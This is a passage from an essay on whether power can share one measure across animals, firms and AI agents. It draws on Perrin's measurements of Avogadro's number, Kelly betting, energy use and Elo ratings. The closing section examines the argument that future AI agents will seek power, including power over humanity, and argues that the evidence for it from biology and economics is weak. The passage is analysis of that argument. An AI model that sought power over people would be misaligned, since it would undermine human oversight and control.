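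*Selection for short-term empowerment accelerates the evolution of homeostatic neural cellular automata* (2023) also found that the time horizon mattered. The study evolved simulated colonies of cells that had to hold a target shape. Colonies held their shape better when the researchers selected for empowerment as well as shape, but the benefit shrank as the delay between a cell's actions and its later sensations grew.

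In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) put three kinds of agent in a small world with food in two opposite corners. Each step used energy, and agents could see whether a corner had food only when they got there. One agent maximized its empowerment over the next five steps. Another tried to keep the widest variety of future actions open. The third used *active inference*, which here meant avoiding starvation and staying where it could observe the food reliably.

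The empowerment agent settled near one food source because the other was eight steps away, beyond its horizon. The active inference agent did much the same when its choices were least random, and survived for an average of 4,883 steps. When its choices were most random, it explored more but survived for only 539. The agent designed to seek varied future actions moved between the corners far more often than either, so it and the empowerment agent behaved in opposite ways even though both were keeping their options open.

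This experiment shows what happens when agents pursue different aims. It doesn't show whether more empowered individuals live longer, because that would require measuring both empowerment and survival in many agents of the same kind.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* comes closer to what biologists study. It simulated two physically linked agents, each trying to maximize its own empowerment. A dominance hierarchy formed when one agent was stronger, but the two cooperated when they were about equally strong. Seeking empowerment can therefore produce a pattern seen in animal groups, but this doesn't show that a dominant baboon has more empowerment than a subordinate one.

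### People and AI agents in the same game

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured empowerment in people and AI agents in the same video game. In the study, 24 adults and 26 children played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and must eat, drink and sleep. They had up to 20 minutes and were not told what to aim for. The researchers also trained several kinds of AI agent on the game.

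Players with higher empowerment unlocked more of the game's achievements, such as making a pickaxe. The amount of new information players gathered was not clearly related to their achievements, perhaps because they could learn a lot by trying actions that had no effect. The variety of situations they met was related to both their achievements and their empowerment. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, empowerment agreed with achievement but was hard to distinguish from variety.

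The way the researchers calculated empowerment may explain some of this. They added it up over every situation a player had met, and actions the player hadn't tried added almost nothing to the total. Someone who tried more things in more places would therefore score higher even if they never had much control at any one moment.

The gap was larger for the web agents that Song and colleagues tested. The agents' success correlated at 0.39 with empowerment and at 0.16 with the variety of situations they visited. With so few cases, though, that gap could easily be due to chance.

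Comparing people with AI agents also requires measurement invariance, meaning that the same score must reflect the same thing in both groups. Two of the trained agents in Crafter had more empowerment than the children, but AI agents needed over a hundred times as much play as people to reach similar performance. Since 77% of the children had already played Minecraft, a child might know exactly what an action would do without having tried it. The measure would not distinguish that child from an agent that had no idea.

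*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) later trained agents in Crafter to seek empowerment directly. The agents unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that didn't reward achievements. They also learned to avoid or kill enemies. The study left health, hunger and thirst out of the empowerment measure because an agent could otherwise have gained empowerment by learning to damage its own health. Those variables therefore didn't build a link with survival into the measure, although death still ended an agent's control.

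Ji and colleagues rewarded agents only for staying alive, and the agents learned to survive but not to make complex tools. This suggests that empowerment and survival are different constructs, even if seeking empowerment often helps an agent survive.

### Which comparisons are missing?

The table shows how close researchers have come to measuring one case with the methods of two fields.

| Fields | Closest case | What is missing |
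|---|---|---|
| Biology and economics | firms as an evolving population | a measure of fitness other than growth in market share |
| Economics and AI research | AI agents that run a shop or set prices | empowerment or POWER |
| Biology and AI research | simulated creatures, people playing Crafter | RHP, rank or number of offspring |
| All three | none | everything |

Someone could fill the last row with a simulation in which creatures fight over food, breed and sell things to one another. The programmers would know every cost and probability, so they could calculate RHP, fitness, markups and empowerment for each creature. If these measures of power agreed more closely with each other than with size, that would be evidence that they capture one thing, at least in the simulated world. But the programmers would also have decided how strength helps a creature trade, so they might have built in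 the agreement.

Cronbach and Meehl describe another way to connect measures that never apply to the same case. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, although they can't measure both in the same way. This is justified because a well-tested theory ties both procedures to a single quantity. With an equally good theory of power, we could connect a measure for baboons to one for firms without finding a case where both apply. But the theory would have to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong, such as how much a firm's markup should rise when the firm can bring about twice as many outcomes.

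## Why did Avogadro's number unite Perrin's methods?

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Jean Perrin compared values of Avogadro's number calculated from measurements of unrelated things, including the drift of resin grains in water, the blueness of the sky and the decay of radium. The values roughly agreed, which helped end a century of argument about whether atoms exist. A theory of power would have to show similar agreement between measurements of power in baboons and firms.

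### A number with a meaning but no value

Avogadro's number, N, is the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen, which is also the number in 2 grams of hydrogen or 18 grams of water. The idea goes back to 1811, when Amedeo Avogadro proposed that equal volumes of any two gases, at the same temperature and pressure, contain equal numbers of molecules. A litre of oxygen weighs 16 times as much as a litre of hydrogen, so if Avogadro was right, an oxygen molecule weighs 16 times as much as a hydrogen molecule.

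Chemists could work out such ratios without knowing what a single molecule weighed. Perrin (1926), in *Discontinuous Structure of Matter*, pointed out that every chemical formula would stay the same if all atoms became a thousand times smaller. Physicists had estimated N from the viscosity of gases, but their results ranged from 4 × 10²³ to 12 × 10²³ and depended on simplifying assumptions, such as spherical molecules.

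Scientists knew what Avogadro's number counts before they could measure it, so if two of them found different values, at least one had to be wrong.

### Weighing a molecule with grains of resin

Air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their random motion spreads them out. Heavier molecules stay lower. At 20°C, the density of oxygen would halve every 5.4 kilometres, and the density of hydrogen, whose molecules are 16 times lighter, every 86 kilometres.

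Perrin guessed that grains just large enough to see under a microscope would behave like the molecules of an extremely heavy gas when suspended in water. If so, they should thin out with height according to

ln(n₁/n₂) = N × mgh / (RT),

where n₁ and n₂ are the concentrations of grains at a lower and a higher level, h is the height between the levels, m is the mass of a grain minus the mass of the water it displaces, g is the acceleration due to gravity and T is the absolute temperature. R is the gas constant, which physicists already knew from ordinary measurements of gases. Perrin could measure everything in the equation except N without knowing anything about the number of molecules.

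The hard part was getting grains of equal size. Perrin made them from gamboge, a yellow resin, and sorted them in a centrifuge. After several months, a kilogram of resin had yielded a few tenths of a gram of suitable grains. He found their size in three ways, which agreed closely: lining them up and measuring the rows, weighing a known number of them, and timing how fast a cloud of them sank. The timing method relied on Stokes's law, a formula for the drag on a sphere moving through a liquid. According to the Einstein Papers, an edition of Albert Einstein's writings and letters, Perrin tested whether this law held for such small grains after others challenged the assumption.

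To count the grains, Perrin narrowed the microscope's view to a tiny hole, so that he saw no more than five or six at a time, and took thousands of readings at different depths. In one experiment, the concentrations at four equally spaced levels were in the proportions 100, 47, 22.6 and 12. The equation requires the concentration to fall by the same factor with each step up, as in 100, 48, 23 and 11.1.

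We can roughly calculate N from Perrin's best experiment. The grains had a radius of 0.367 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and their concentration halved with every 6 micrometres of height. Oxygen's concentration halves over a height 900 million times as great, so a grain's weight, minus the weight of the water it displaces, must be about 900 million times that of an oxygen molecule. That difference is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ grams, so an oxygen molecule weighs about 4.5 × 10⁻²³ grams, and there are about 7 × 10²³ of them in 32 grams. Perrin's more careful calculation gave 6.8 × 10²³.

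Perrin and his co-workers then varied the conditions. They used grains of another resin, grains whose volumes differed by up to a factor of 50, a glycerine mixture 125 times as viscous as water, and temperatures from −9°C to 60°C. Their values for Avogadro's number stayed between 6.5 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³.

### Following a grain as it wanders

Grains in water also move about at random, which is called Brownian motion. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far they should go if collisions with molecules cause the movement. The average squared distance that a grain moves along one direction in a time t should be

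x² = RTt / (3πaηN),

where a is the radius of the grain and η is the viscosity of the liquid. The larger N is, the smaller each molecule's push and the more evenly the pushes cancel, so the less the grain moves.

Perrin marked the positions of grains every 30 seconds. For grains with a radius of 0.367 micrometres, the average squared distance moved between marks was 61.5 square micrometres in the plane of the microscope's view, and half that, 30.7, along one direction. If the water was at 20°C, Einstein's formula gives 6.9 × 10²³ for Avogadro's number.

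The displacement method doesn't require the weight of the grains or their concentration at different heights, and the height method doesn't require a clock. Both require the radius of the grains, so they aren't completely independent, but an error in the radius would have affected them differently. If Perrin had measured the radius as 5% too small, the height method would have made N 17% too high, and the displacement method only 5% too high. A large error would therefore have made the two results disagree.

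The near-perfect match between the two results was partly luck. Perrin had watched the wandering grains close to the bottom of the container, and his collaborator René Costantin later found that a nearby wall slows them. Away from the walls, the displacement method gave 6.4 × 10²³, and the two methods still agreed to within about 6%.

### Thirteen values

In 1913 Perrin put the results of thirteen methods, his own and other people's, into one table.

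| What was measured | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Grains thinning with height | 6.83 |
| Grains moving at random | 6.88 |
| Grains rotating at random | 6.5 |
| Grains diffusing through a liquid | 6.9 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Blueness of the sky | 6.0 (marked as doubtful) |
| Light from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Electric charge on tiny spheres in a gas | 6.8 |
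| Radioactivity: charge on the particles | 6.25 |
| Radioactivity: helium produced | 6.4 |
| Radioactivity: radium lost | 7.1 |
| Radioactivity: energy released | 6.0 |

Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number average 6.6 × 10²³, about 10% above the modern figure of 6.022 × 10²³, and the highest is 25% too high. Eleven of the thirteen are above the modern figure, which suggests that some of the methods shared an error. Their agreement was better evidence that they measured the same quantity than that they measured it accurately.

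The helium method shows how different some of Perrin's methods were, since its calculation involves neither grains nor viscosity. A gram of radium gives off 34 billion helium atoms a second, which physicists could count with an electrical detector. In a year, this produces 0.039 cubic centimetres of helium, containing about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ atoms. Avogadro's number of helium atoms fills 22,400 cubic centimetres, so that number must be about 6.2 × 10²³.

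### What made the agreement possible

Four things allowed such different experiments to count as measurements of one quantity:

- N had a definition that didn't depend on any way of measuring it.
- Each phenomenon had a *bridging equation*, a tested law that connects something observable to the shared quantity. Perrin could test parts of these equations without knowing N. For example, Einstein's formula implies that a grain should wander twice as far, on average, in four times as long, and it did.
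- Scientists could measure the other quantities in each equation separately. If Perrin hadn't known the radius of the grains, he could have chosen whatever radius gave the N he wanted.
- The values could have disagreed. If the grains had stayed evenly spread at every height, the height method would have made N zero. If they had all sunk to the bottom, it would have made N infinite.

*Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number* quotes Einstein as writing that if his prediction about the grains proved wrong, this would be a weighty argument against the molecular theory of heat.

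In 1908 Victor Henri filmed moving grains and concluded that Einstein's formula didn't describe them. Coko explains in *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* that Perrin at first suspected a false assumption in Einstein's reasoning. Perrin and his students then tested the formula using grains whose size they already knew, and to their surprise it worked.

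Einstein's calculation of N from the viscosity of solutions also conflicted with the value from Max Planck's theory of the light given off by hot bodies. Letters in the Einstein Papers show that Einstein asked a colleague to recheck the work. The Einstein Papers give the recalculated value as 6.56 × 10²³, close to the others.

People looked for mistakes in both cases because two correct methods couldn't give different values of N. Measures of power, however, can conflict without any mistake. For example, empowerment and POWER can disagree about the employees with a veto and a request.

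### Did the agreement prove that atoms exist?

The philosophers Wesley Salmon and Nancy Cartwright argue that the matching results are evidence of a common cause, the molecules themselves. If there were no molecules, it would be a remarkable coincidence for so many methods to give the same number. If each method were equally likely to give any of ten very different values, the chance that the other twelve would match the first by luck would be one in a trillion. Even if we count the four methods that used grains in a liquid as one, and the four that used radioactivity as one, the chance would be one in a million.

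Coko thinks the agreement also supported the assumptions behind the methods. For instance, Perrin's height experiment assumed that visible grains behave like gas molecules, and it couldn't by itself show both that this was true and that the resulting N was correct. Agreement with methods based on other assumptions was evidence for both. This argument works only if the scientists hadn't adjusted their results to match, and Perrin noted that most of them had worked at about the same time without knowing each other's results. Robert Hudson, whose view Coko also describes, considers the methods less independent because he thinks Perrin used the height method, which Perrin trusted most, to check the rest.

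Bas van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, gives a more modest account of Perrin's achievement. Atomic theory had long included quantities that nobody could measure, such as the number and weight of molecules. Van Fraassen follows the mathematician Hermann Weyl in holding that a good theory must make each of its quantities measurable under some conditions, and that different ways of measuring a quantity must agree. The measurements may rely on the theory's own equations, as long as the results could have contradicted the theory. In van Fraassen's view, Perrin completed the measurements that atomic theory needed, but this didn't prove that atoms exist. Perrin's models also treated molecules as hard, perfectly elastic spheres, though physicists already had evidence against this.

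Chen and Hricko, in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality*, take a position in between. They argue that if scientists can determine by experiment how many of something a given amount of matter contains, they have a strong reason to believe it exists. Perrin's work therefore supported a minimal belief that matter consists of separate particles too small to see, but it didn't confirm most other claims of atomic theory. Some of these were false, such as that atoms can't be divided and that all atoms of an element are identical.

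Chen and Hricko's position seems the most reasonable. It is hard to believe that so many methods agreed by coincidence, but we can infer little about what particles are like from how many there are.

A common quantity would be useful even if van Fraassen is right. Perrin showed that we can combine two of the equations so that N disappears. Combining the height equation with Einstein's formula, for example, gives

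x² = mgh × t / (3πaη × ln(n₁/n₂)).

We can use how quickly the grains thin out with height to predict how far a grain will wander, without mentioning molecules. Perrin's best experiments give a predicted mean squared displacement of about 30 square micrometres in 30 seconds, and he measured 30.7. Perrin also noted that someone who measured the light from a furnace could predict how fast grains would spread through water. If power were a shared quantity, similar predictions should be possible, and we could learn something new about firms or software agents by measuring baboons competing for fruit.

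### Power isn't a constant

Perrin's methods had to agree because Avogadro's number is the same everywhere. Power varies from one agent to another, so if thirteen studies of different animals, firms and programs all gave the same figure, we would suspect the measurements were wrong. Energy and temperature are better models for power than Avogadro's number, because they also vary from case to case but each has a common scale.

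In the 1840s the English physicist James Joule used falling weights to turn paddles in a tank of water, and measured how much the water warmed. By 1850 he had concluded that it takes 772 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by 1°F, which is within 1% of the modern figure. The amounts of work and heat differed between experiments, but the ratio between them was always about the same. Joule also found broadly similar ratios with electric currents and compressed air.

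Power would work like this only if agents could convert one kind into another at a fixed rate, whatever route they took. A machine that gained energy by turning work into heat and back would be a perpetual motion machine. But if a firm spends $1 million on lobbying and gets a tariff that earns it $10 million, it has turned money into influence and back into ten times as much money.

An agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. The hermit who learns to grow better crops, for example, can do more than before without reducing what others can do. Some kinds of power-over may be roughly conserved, so that one agent's gain is a loss to others. But power would have to be conserved in general to support the objection that the firm's extra money came from its customers, as a machine's extra work might come from fuel.

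Scientists put different thermometers on one scale without relying on conservation. Suppose we fill a thermometer with water, mark the freezing and boiling points, and divide the space between them into 100 equal degrees. It will read only about 28 at 50°C, because water expands more per degree as it gets hotter. We can correct this by putting the water thermometer in the same bath as a more reliable one and making a table of their readings.

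Some measures of power can be matched in the same way. For the robot choosing among rooms with evenly spread rewards, 2.81 bits of empowerment always corresponded to a POWER of 0.875, and a table could convert any empowerment value to a POWER value or back.

But a table can't help when two measures rank cases in opposite orders. Water shrinks as it warms from 0°C to 4°C, so the water thermometer's reading falls while the temperature rises, and the same reading can mean two temperatures. Physicists can attribute the disagreement to the water because other thermometers and a good theory of heat show that it is the exception. Empowerment and POWER also rank the veto and the request in opposite orders, but we have no similar reason to attribute the disagreement to either measure.

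A common temperature scale also needed chains of overlapping measurements. A gas thermometer and an instrument that measures the glow of hot objects both work on a furnace, so the second can extend the scale to things too hot for the first. For power, we would need cases that link baboons to firms and firms to AI agents, and the comparisons along the chain would have to be consistent. Heat never flows in a circle from one object to a second, then to a third and back to the first, but power-over can. For example, a parent can send a child to bed, the child can get anything from a grandparent, and the grandparent can overrule the parent.

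Even a consistent chain would only rank things by power, as the earliest thermometers only ranked them by temperature. Thermodynamics later supplied a true zero and a degree that doesn't depend on any particular liquid, which is why physicists can say that one object is twice as hot as another. Without a similar theory of power, we might learn that a software agent is more powerful than a baboon, but not that it is three times as powerful.

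## Could any common unit do for power what Avogadro's number did for atoms?

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that power is as fundamental to social science as energy is to physics. Wealth, armies, civil authority and influence over opinion are all forms of power, and none is more basic than the rest. Each can turn into the others, as when a rich family pays for propaganda or a general seizes the treasury. Russell wanted social scientists to look for the laws governing these changes.

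Joule found a fixed rate of exchange between work and heat, which are both measured as energy. Nobody has found a fixed rate between money and public opinion, and Russell didn't propose one. He also thought that if two artists both want to paint well and get rich, but one only paints well and the other only gets rich, there is no way to estimate which of them has more power. Tarsney's proof about the veto and the request points to a similar limit, since no complete ranking of positions can predict which one agents with unknown goals would choose. Peter Stone, introducing George Orwell's *Review of Russell's Power*, writes that few people would say Russell achieved what he set out to do.

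A narrower unit might still work. The main candidates are bits, energy, money and win rates. To do what Avogadro's number did, a unit would need a definition that doesn't depend on one way of measuring it. It would also need a tested bridging equation in each field, with everything else in those equations measured separately. Finally, the results must have been able to disagree.

### What a tip is worth to a gambler

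Bits are the most promising candidate because they already connect money with biological fitness. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire while bets at even odds are still open. The wire is noisy, so some of the results are wrong.

Suppose the wire is right 80% of the time. Staking everything on every game gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler will go broke the first time the wire is wrong. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if the stake is always the same fraction of it, 2q − 1, where q is the chance that the wire is right. Here the fraction is 60%, so a win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.6 and a loss multiplies it by 0.4. After eight wins and two losses, $100 becomes

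100 × 1.6⁸ × 0.4² = $687,

which is the same as growing by a factor of 1.21 in every game. Kelly's general formula for the growth rate is

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q),

where G is the number of times the money doubles per game. If q is 0.8, G is 0.278, and 2 to the power 0.278 is 1.21. The formula is also Shannon's formula for how much information such a wire carries. A wire that carries 0.278 bits per game therefore lets the gambler's money double 0.278 times per game.

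### What a cue is worth to a plant

*The fitness value of information* (Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2010) showed that the same equation can hold for organisms. Suppose each seed of an annual plant develops into either a wet-year or a dry-year type, and wet and dry years are equally likely. Each seed leaves two offspring if its type matches the year and none otherwise. A plant that made only one type would soon have no descendants. It does best by making half its seeds of each type, which keeps the population constant.

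Now suppose that early rain or its absence predicts the year correctly 80% of the time. The plant's best response is to make 80% of its seeds the type suited to the predicted year. The population then grows by a factor of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 when the cue is right and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 when it is wrong. These factors are the same as the gambler's, so in the long run the population grows by a factor of 1.21 per generation.

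The *fitness value of information* is the increase in long-run growth that a cue makes possible. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues proved that it can't exceed the information the cue carries about the environment, and that the two are equal if the plant can divide its seeds so that it effectively bets on each kind of year in proportion to its probability. The table keeps the cue the same and varies how well a mismatched seed does.

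| Offspring of a mismatched seed | Growth without the cue | Growth with the cue | Value of the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1.00 | × 1.21 | 0.278 bits |
| 0.5 | × 1.25 | × 1.52 | 0.278 bits |
| 1 | × 1.50 | × 1.74 | 0.215 bits |
| 2 | × 2.00 | × 2.00 | 0 bits |

In the third row, mismatched seeds do so well that even making every seed the predicted type amounts to betting only two thirds on that type, when the best bet would be 80%. In the last row, the type makes no difference, so the cue is useless. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues give the example that knowing when the sun rises on Mars takes as many bits as knowing when it rises on Earth, but wouldn't help an organism on Earth.

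This is a real bridge between two fields, and it meets all four conditions. A biologist could find out how reliable the early rain is from weather records and measure growth by counting plants, and the results might not fit the equation. But the equation holds only in certain circumstances:

- The gains have to compound. A gambler who may bet only one dollar a week, and can't reinvest the winnings, makes 60 cents a week on average from the same wire, and the money doesn't grow exponentially.
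- Everyone has to get the same cue. Kobayashi and Sughiyama (2019), in *Fitness Gain of Individually Sensed Information by Cells*, showed that a signal is worth more than its information if each individual senses it separately. If each seed had its own cue, right 80% of the time, then about 80% of seeds would match the weather every year. The population would grow by a factor of 1.6 each year, so a cue that carries 0.278 bits would be worth 0.678.

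Other models give a different equation. In *From bit to it*, which models a cell's metabolism, the cell loses half as much growth to uncertainty with each extra bit of information about the food supply.

### Learning about the world and controlling it

Kelly's equation concerns how much an agent learns about the world, whereas empowerment is how much the agent can affect it. The plant gets 0.278 bits of information about the weather but can't change the weather.

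*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as how much its observations influence its actions, measured in bits, and proves that it equals the empowerment of the agent's environment. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, the influence of Alice's bets on Bob's is both Alice's empowerment and Bob's plasticity.

In another of their examples, a mouse can walk through a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely. Either room can give the mouse up to one bit per step, but in the first the mouse can only react to the light, while in the second it controls it. If we used the bits in Kelly's equation to measure power, the mouse would seem most powerful in the room where it controls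 nothing. Abel and colleagues also prove that no agent can have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same period.

There can't be a similar general equation that connects growth with bits of control. Suppose a farmer sows the whole harvest every year, and each seed sown in a dry field yields two seeds. A tap that waters the field would raise the yield to 64. Control of the tap gives the farmer one bit of empowerment and multiplies growth by 32, which is five doublings. A tap that fills an unused pond also gives the farmer one bit, but adds nothing to the harvest. One bit of shared information about the weather can at most double a population's growth per generation, but there is no such limit on how much one bit of control can increase growth.

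### Does more energy mean more control?

In physics, power is energy per unit of time. Energy is the only one of the four candidates that we can measure directly for a baboon, a firm and a computer running an AI agent. Some biologists have also treated energy as central to evolution.

In *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922), Lotka argued that the advantage goes to the organisms best at capturing available energy and using it to preserve their species. *What did Lotka really say?* stresses the word "available", meaning energy that can do work. The sea contains a vast amount of heat, for example, but a fish can't live on it.

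Lotka went on to propose that natural selection tends to maximize the flow of energy through living systems, within their constraints. *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics* (Hall and McWhirter, 2023) describes how the ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton later refined this idea. Suppose a basket of rocks, connected to a rope over a pulley, pulls a basket of coal out of a mine. If the rocks are much heavier than the coal, the coal rises fast, but each load is small and most of the energy is wasted. If the two weigh nearly the same, the coal rises very slowly. The system does the most useful work per minute when the rocks are about twice as heavy as the coal, although half the energy is then wasted. So even for a pulley, the energy used is a poor guide to the useful work done.

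The phrase about constraints also makes Lotka's principle hard to test. Lotka thought the advantage goes to organisms that use a lot of energy when it is plentiful, and to efficient ones when it is scarce. So a species that uses more energy than its rivals and one that uses less could both fit the principle, unless someone specifies the constraints beforehand.

Biologists still disagree about how energy relates to fitness. Supporters of the "equal fitness paradigm" hold that all species have about the same energetic fitness, whatever their size. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* gives their equation as

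E = P × G × F × Q,

where P is how much new tissue an animal produces per year for each gram of its body, G is the generation time, F is the fraction of this tissue that ends up in surviving offspring, and Q is the energy in a gram of tissue, about 22.4 kilojoules. With invented numbers, a mouse might produce 4 grams per gram a year over a generation of half a year, and an elephant 0.08 grams over a generation of 25 years. If half of this goes into surviving offspring, each species leaves one gram of them per gram of parent, so E is 22.4 kilojoules per gram for both.

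Glazier (2026) replies in *Are All Species Created Equal?* that this result only restates the fact that parents in a stable population replace themselves. A deer and a deer mouse may have the same lifetime output, but the mouse population can grow much faster because its generations are shorter. In Glazier's data on birds and mammals, lifetime output per gram also falls with body size, and it still varies about a hundredfold after accounting for size.

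Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2026), in *Reply to Burger et al*, also reject the equal fitness paradigm. They argue that selection favours getting and using as much power as circumstances allow, but they call power "a multidimensional quantity" that includes body mass, muscle force, speed and number of offspring. Neither side offers a single scale of power, because energetic fitness can't show which species are more powerful if all have the same amount, and combining several dimensions requires deciding how to weigh them.

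### Energy use in firms

Fix (2017), in *Energy and institution size*, turned to energy because many explanations of why firms grow depend on things that are hard to observe, such as managers' talent. Fix compared countries, and industries within the United States, and found that where people use more energy, more of them work for large firms and fewer work for themselves. Governments also employ a larger share of workers in countries that use more energy per person. Fix suggests that larger and more complex technologies need more people to work together, and that hierarchies make this easier.

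Fix measures an institution's size by how much human labour it controls, so this is some evidence of a link between energy and power-over. But the data are averages for whole countries and industries, so they don't show that the firm that uses the most energy controls the most people. Similarly, richer countries could have larger firms on average even if the richest firm in each were small.

*Scaling laws in global corporations as a benchmarking approach* (Mastrandrea, ter Burg and colleagues, 2022) treats energy use as part of a firm's metabolism and compares it with four measures of size for individual firms. A good stand-in for energy use should be closely related to it. The table shows how much of the variation in energy use among large firms each measure accounts for, with everything on a logarithmic scale.

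| Measure of size | All 2,416 firms | 305 financial firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 30% | 13% |
| Employees | 21% | 10% |
| Assets | 19% | 13% |
| Market value | 7% | 13% |

A firm with twice the revenue typically uses about 1.9 times as much energy, but individual firms vary widely. This isn't surprising, since a bank can decide whether a steelworks gets a loan while using a tiny fraction of the steelworks' energy.

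Energy matters for control up to a point. Abel and colleagues note that a car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because it can go to more places. But the amount of energy is a poor measure of what an agent can do with it. Two identical servers may use the same amount of electricity while one runs an agent that can spend a company's money and the other runs one that can only sort old weather reports.

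Dividing energy use by mass doesn't help. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* describes Chaisson's theory, which puts organisms and machines on a single scale of energy flow per unit of mass. Chaisson uses the scale to describe evolution, and it would be a strange measure of control. A 70-kilogram person who uses about 100 watts uses about 1.4 watts per kilogram. A two-kilogram toaster that uses 1,000 watts uses 500 watts per kilogram, so on this scale it would be about 350 times as powerful as the person.

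Energy itself easily meets the conditions for a common quantity, but there is no bridging equation from energy to control.

### What money can and can't compare

Money puts very different things on one scale. A firm can use it to buy land, lawyers, advertising or the services of an AI agent. Prices can also pass a test a little like Perrin's. If a dollar buys 0.9 euros and a euro buys 160 yen, a dollar should buy about 144 yen. If it buys noticeably more or less, traders can profit from the difference until it disappears.

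But the price of something doesn't measure the power it gives. Suppose that, in the company whose three shareholders own 49%, 49% and 2%, the 2% holding is worth $2 million for its dividends, and control would be worth another $20 million to either large shareholder. A pension fund that wants only dividends would pay up to $2 million for the holding, but a large shareholder might pay up to $22 million. The current owner has the same voting power whichever of them makes an offer. As with the option to wait before building a factory, the price depends on what the buyer wants.

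The power money gives its owner also depends on other kinds of power. Later in *Power*, Russell points out that factory owners can lock workers out only because the state will keep unauthorized people off the premises. If the state starts to tolerate strikers who occupy the factory, the employees gain a share of the owner's control without buying it.

Money also can't measure what people are unable to buy. An honest judge's verdict has no price, and a witness's testimony is worth less if someone has paid for it. Money is an even worse measure of power among animals. The macaques that groomed the one trained to work the lever were in effect trading grooming for food, so a biologist could express the trained monkey's bargaining power in minutes of grooming, but nobody can convert those minutes into dollars. A zoo might pay $5,000 for a baboon, but that price reflects what zoos want, not what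 the baboon can do to its rivals.

### Ratings from contests

Another option is to measure power by who wins. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating system for chess that biologists now also use to rate dominance among animals and AI researchers use to rate language models. An animal wins when its rival gives way, whereas a language model usually wins when a person prefers its answer to another model's.

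Everyone starts with the same rating, often 1,500. After each contest the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. The ratings then predict future results by the formula

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means a 91% chance. This makes the system testable. If Ann is 200 points above Ben, and Ben is 200 above Cara, then Ann should beat Cara 91% of the time, even if they have never played.

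The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 800 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged. Ratings therefore can't be compared between pools whose players never play each other. Suppose a beginners' club and a grandmasters' club each start everyone at 1,500. After a year, the best beginner has 1,700 points and the weakest grandmaster has 1,300. The formula gives the beginner a 91% chance of winning, although the grandmaster would almost certainly win.

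A few games between the clubs could fix this. If the grandmaster beat the beginner in 10 games out of 11, the grandmaster should be 400 points ahead instead of 400 behind, so we should add 800 points to every rating in the grandmasters' club. People and chess programs can share a scale because they can play the same game.

A baboon rated 1,700 in its troop and a language model rated 1,700 for its answers have no common game that would link their ratings. The model would win at chess, the baboon would win a contest over fruit, and a firm could beat both at raising money, so the result would depend on which contest we chose.

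A shared pool isn't always enough either, because wins can go in a circle, as with the parent, the child and the grandparent. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. If they all meet equally often, their ratings will stay about equal, and the formula will give each player roughly a 50% chance in every game between them, even though the results are certain.

The table compares the four candidates.

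| Candidate | Fields covered | Bridging equation | Independent test | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | all three | growth gained from a shared cue equals the information it carries, or less | compare the cue's reliability with growth | the equation covers learning, not control |
| Energy | all three | none from energy to control | none for control, though energy use is easy to measure | agents that use equal energy can differ greatly in control |
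| Money | economics, and AI agents that trade | market prices | different chains of trades should give the same price | animals don't use it, and some kinds of power aren't for sale |
| Win rates | biology and AI research, in separate pools | the difference in ratings gives the chance of winning | predict contests between rivals that haven't met | separate pools have no common zero, and the choice of contest decides who wins |

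## What follows for claims about power-seeking if there is no common measure?

Without a common unit, nobody can say how much more powerful a software agent is than a baboon. People who argue that AI agents will seek power rarely need such a figure. But if they cite baboons and firms as evidence, they need "power" to mean the same thing for baboons, firms and AI agents.

### From baboons and firms to AI agents

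The argument that draws on all three fields goes roughly like this:

1. Baboons pursue fruit and mates, firms pursue profit, and today's AI agents pursue whatever tasks people give them.
2. All of them do better with more power.
3. So power is useful to agents with very different goals.
4. Future AI agents will therefore probably gain from power too, and seek it.

If copper, iron and silver all conduct electricity, tin probably does too. That generalization relies on finding the same property in each metal. Suppose a biologist supports step 2 with data on fighting ability, an economist with data on markups, and an AI researcher with a calculation of POWER. Their findings are about three different quantities. A future AI agent won't fight as animals do and may sell nothing, so the first two findings are little evidence about it.

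The findings also differ in strength. High-ranking female mammals leave only somewhat more offspring than low-ranking ones, and a café with a high markup may barely cover its rent. But POWER is useful on average by definition, because it is an average of how well an agent could do. Pooling the three makes the evidence from animals and firms look more certain than it is.

The meaning of "power" can change again at the end of the argument, because people who worry about step 4 usually mean power over humanity. An agent can have high POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, and use it to save the whales. Thorstad notes that few versions of the argument discuss at length what power means.

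### Defining power by what it does

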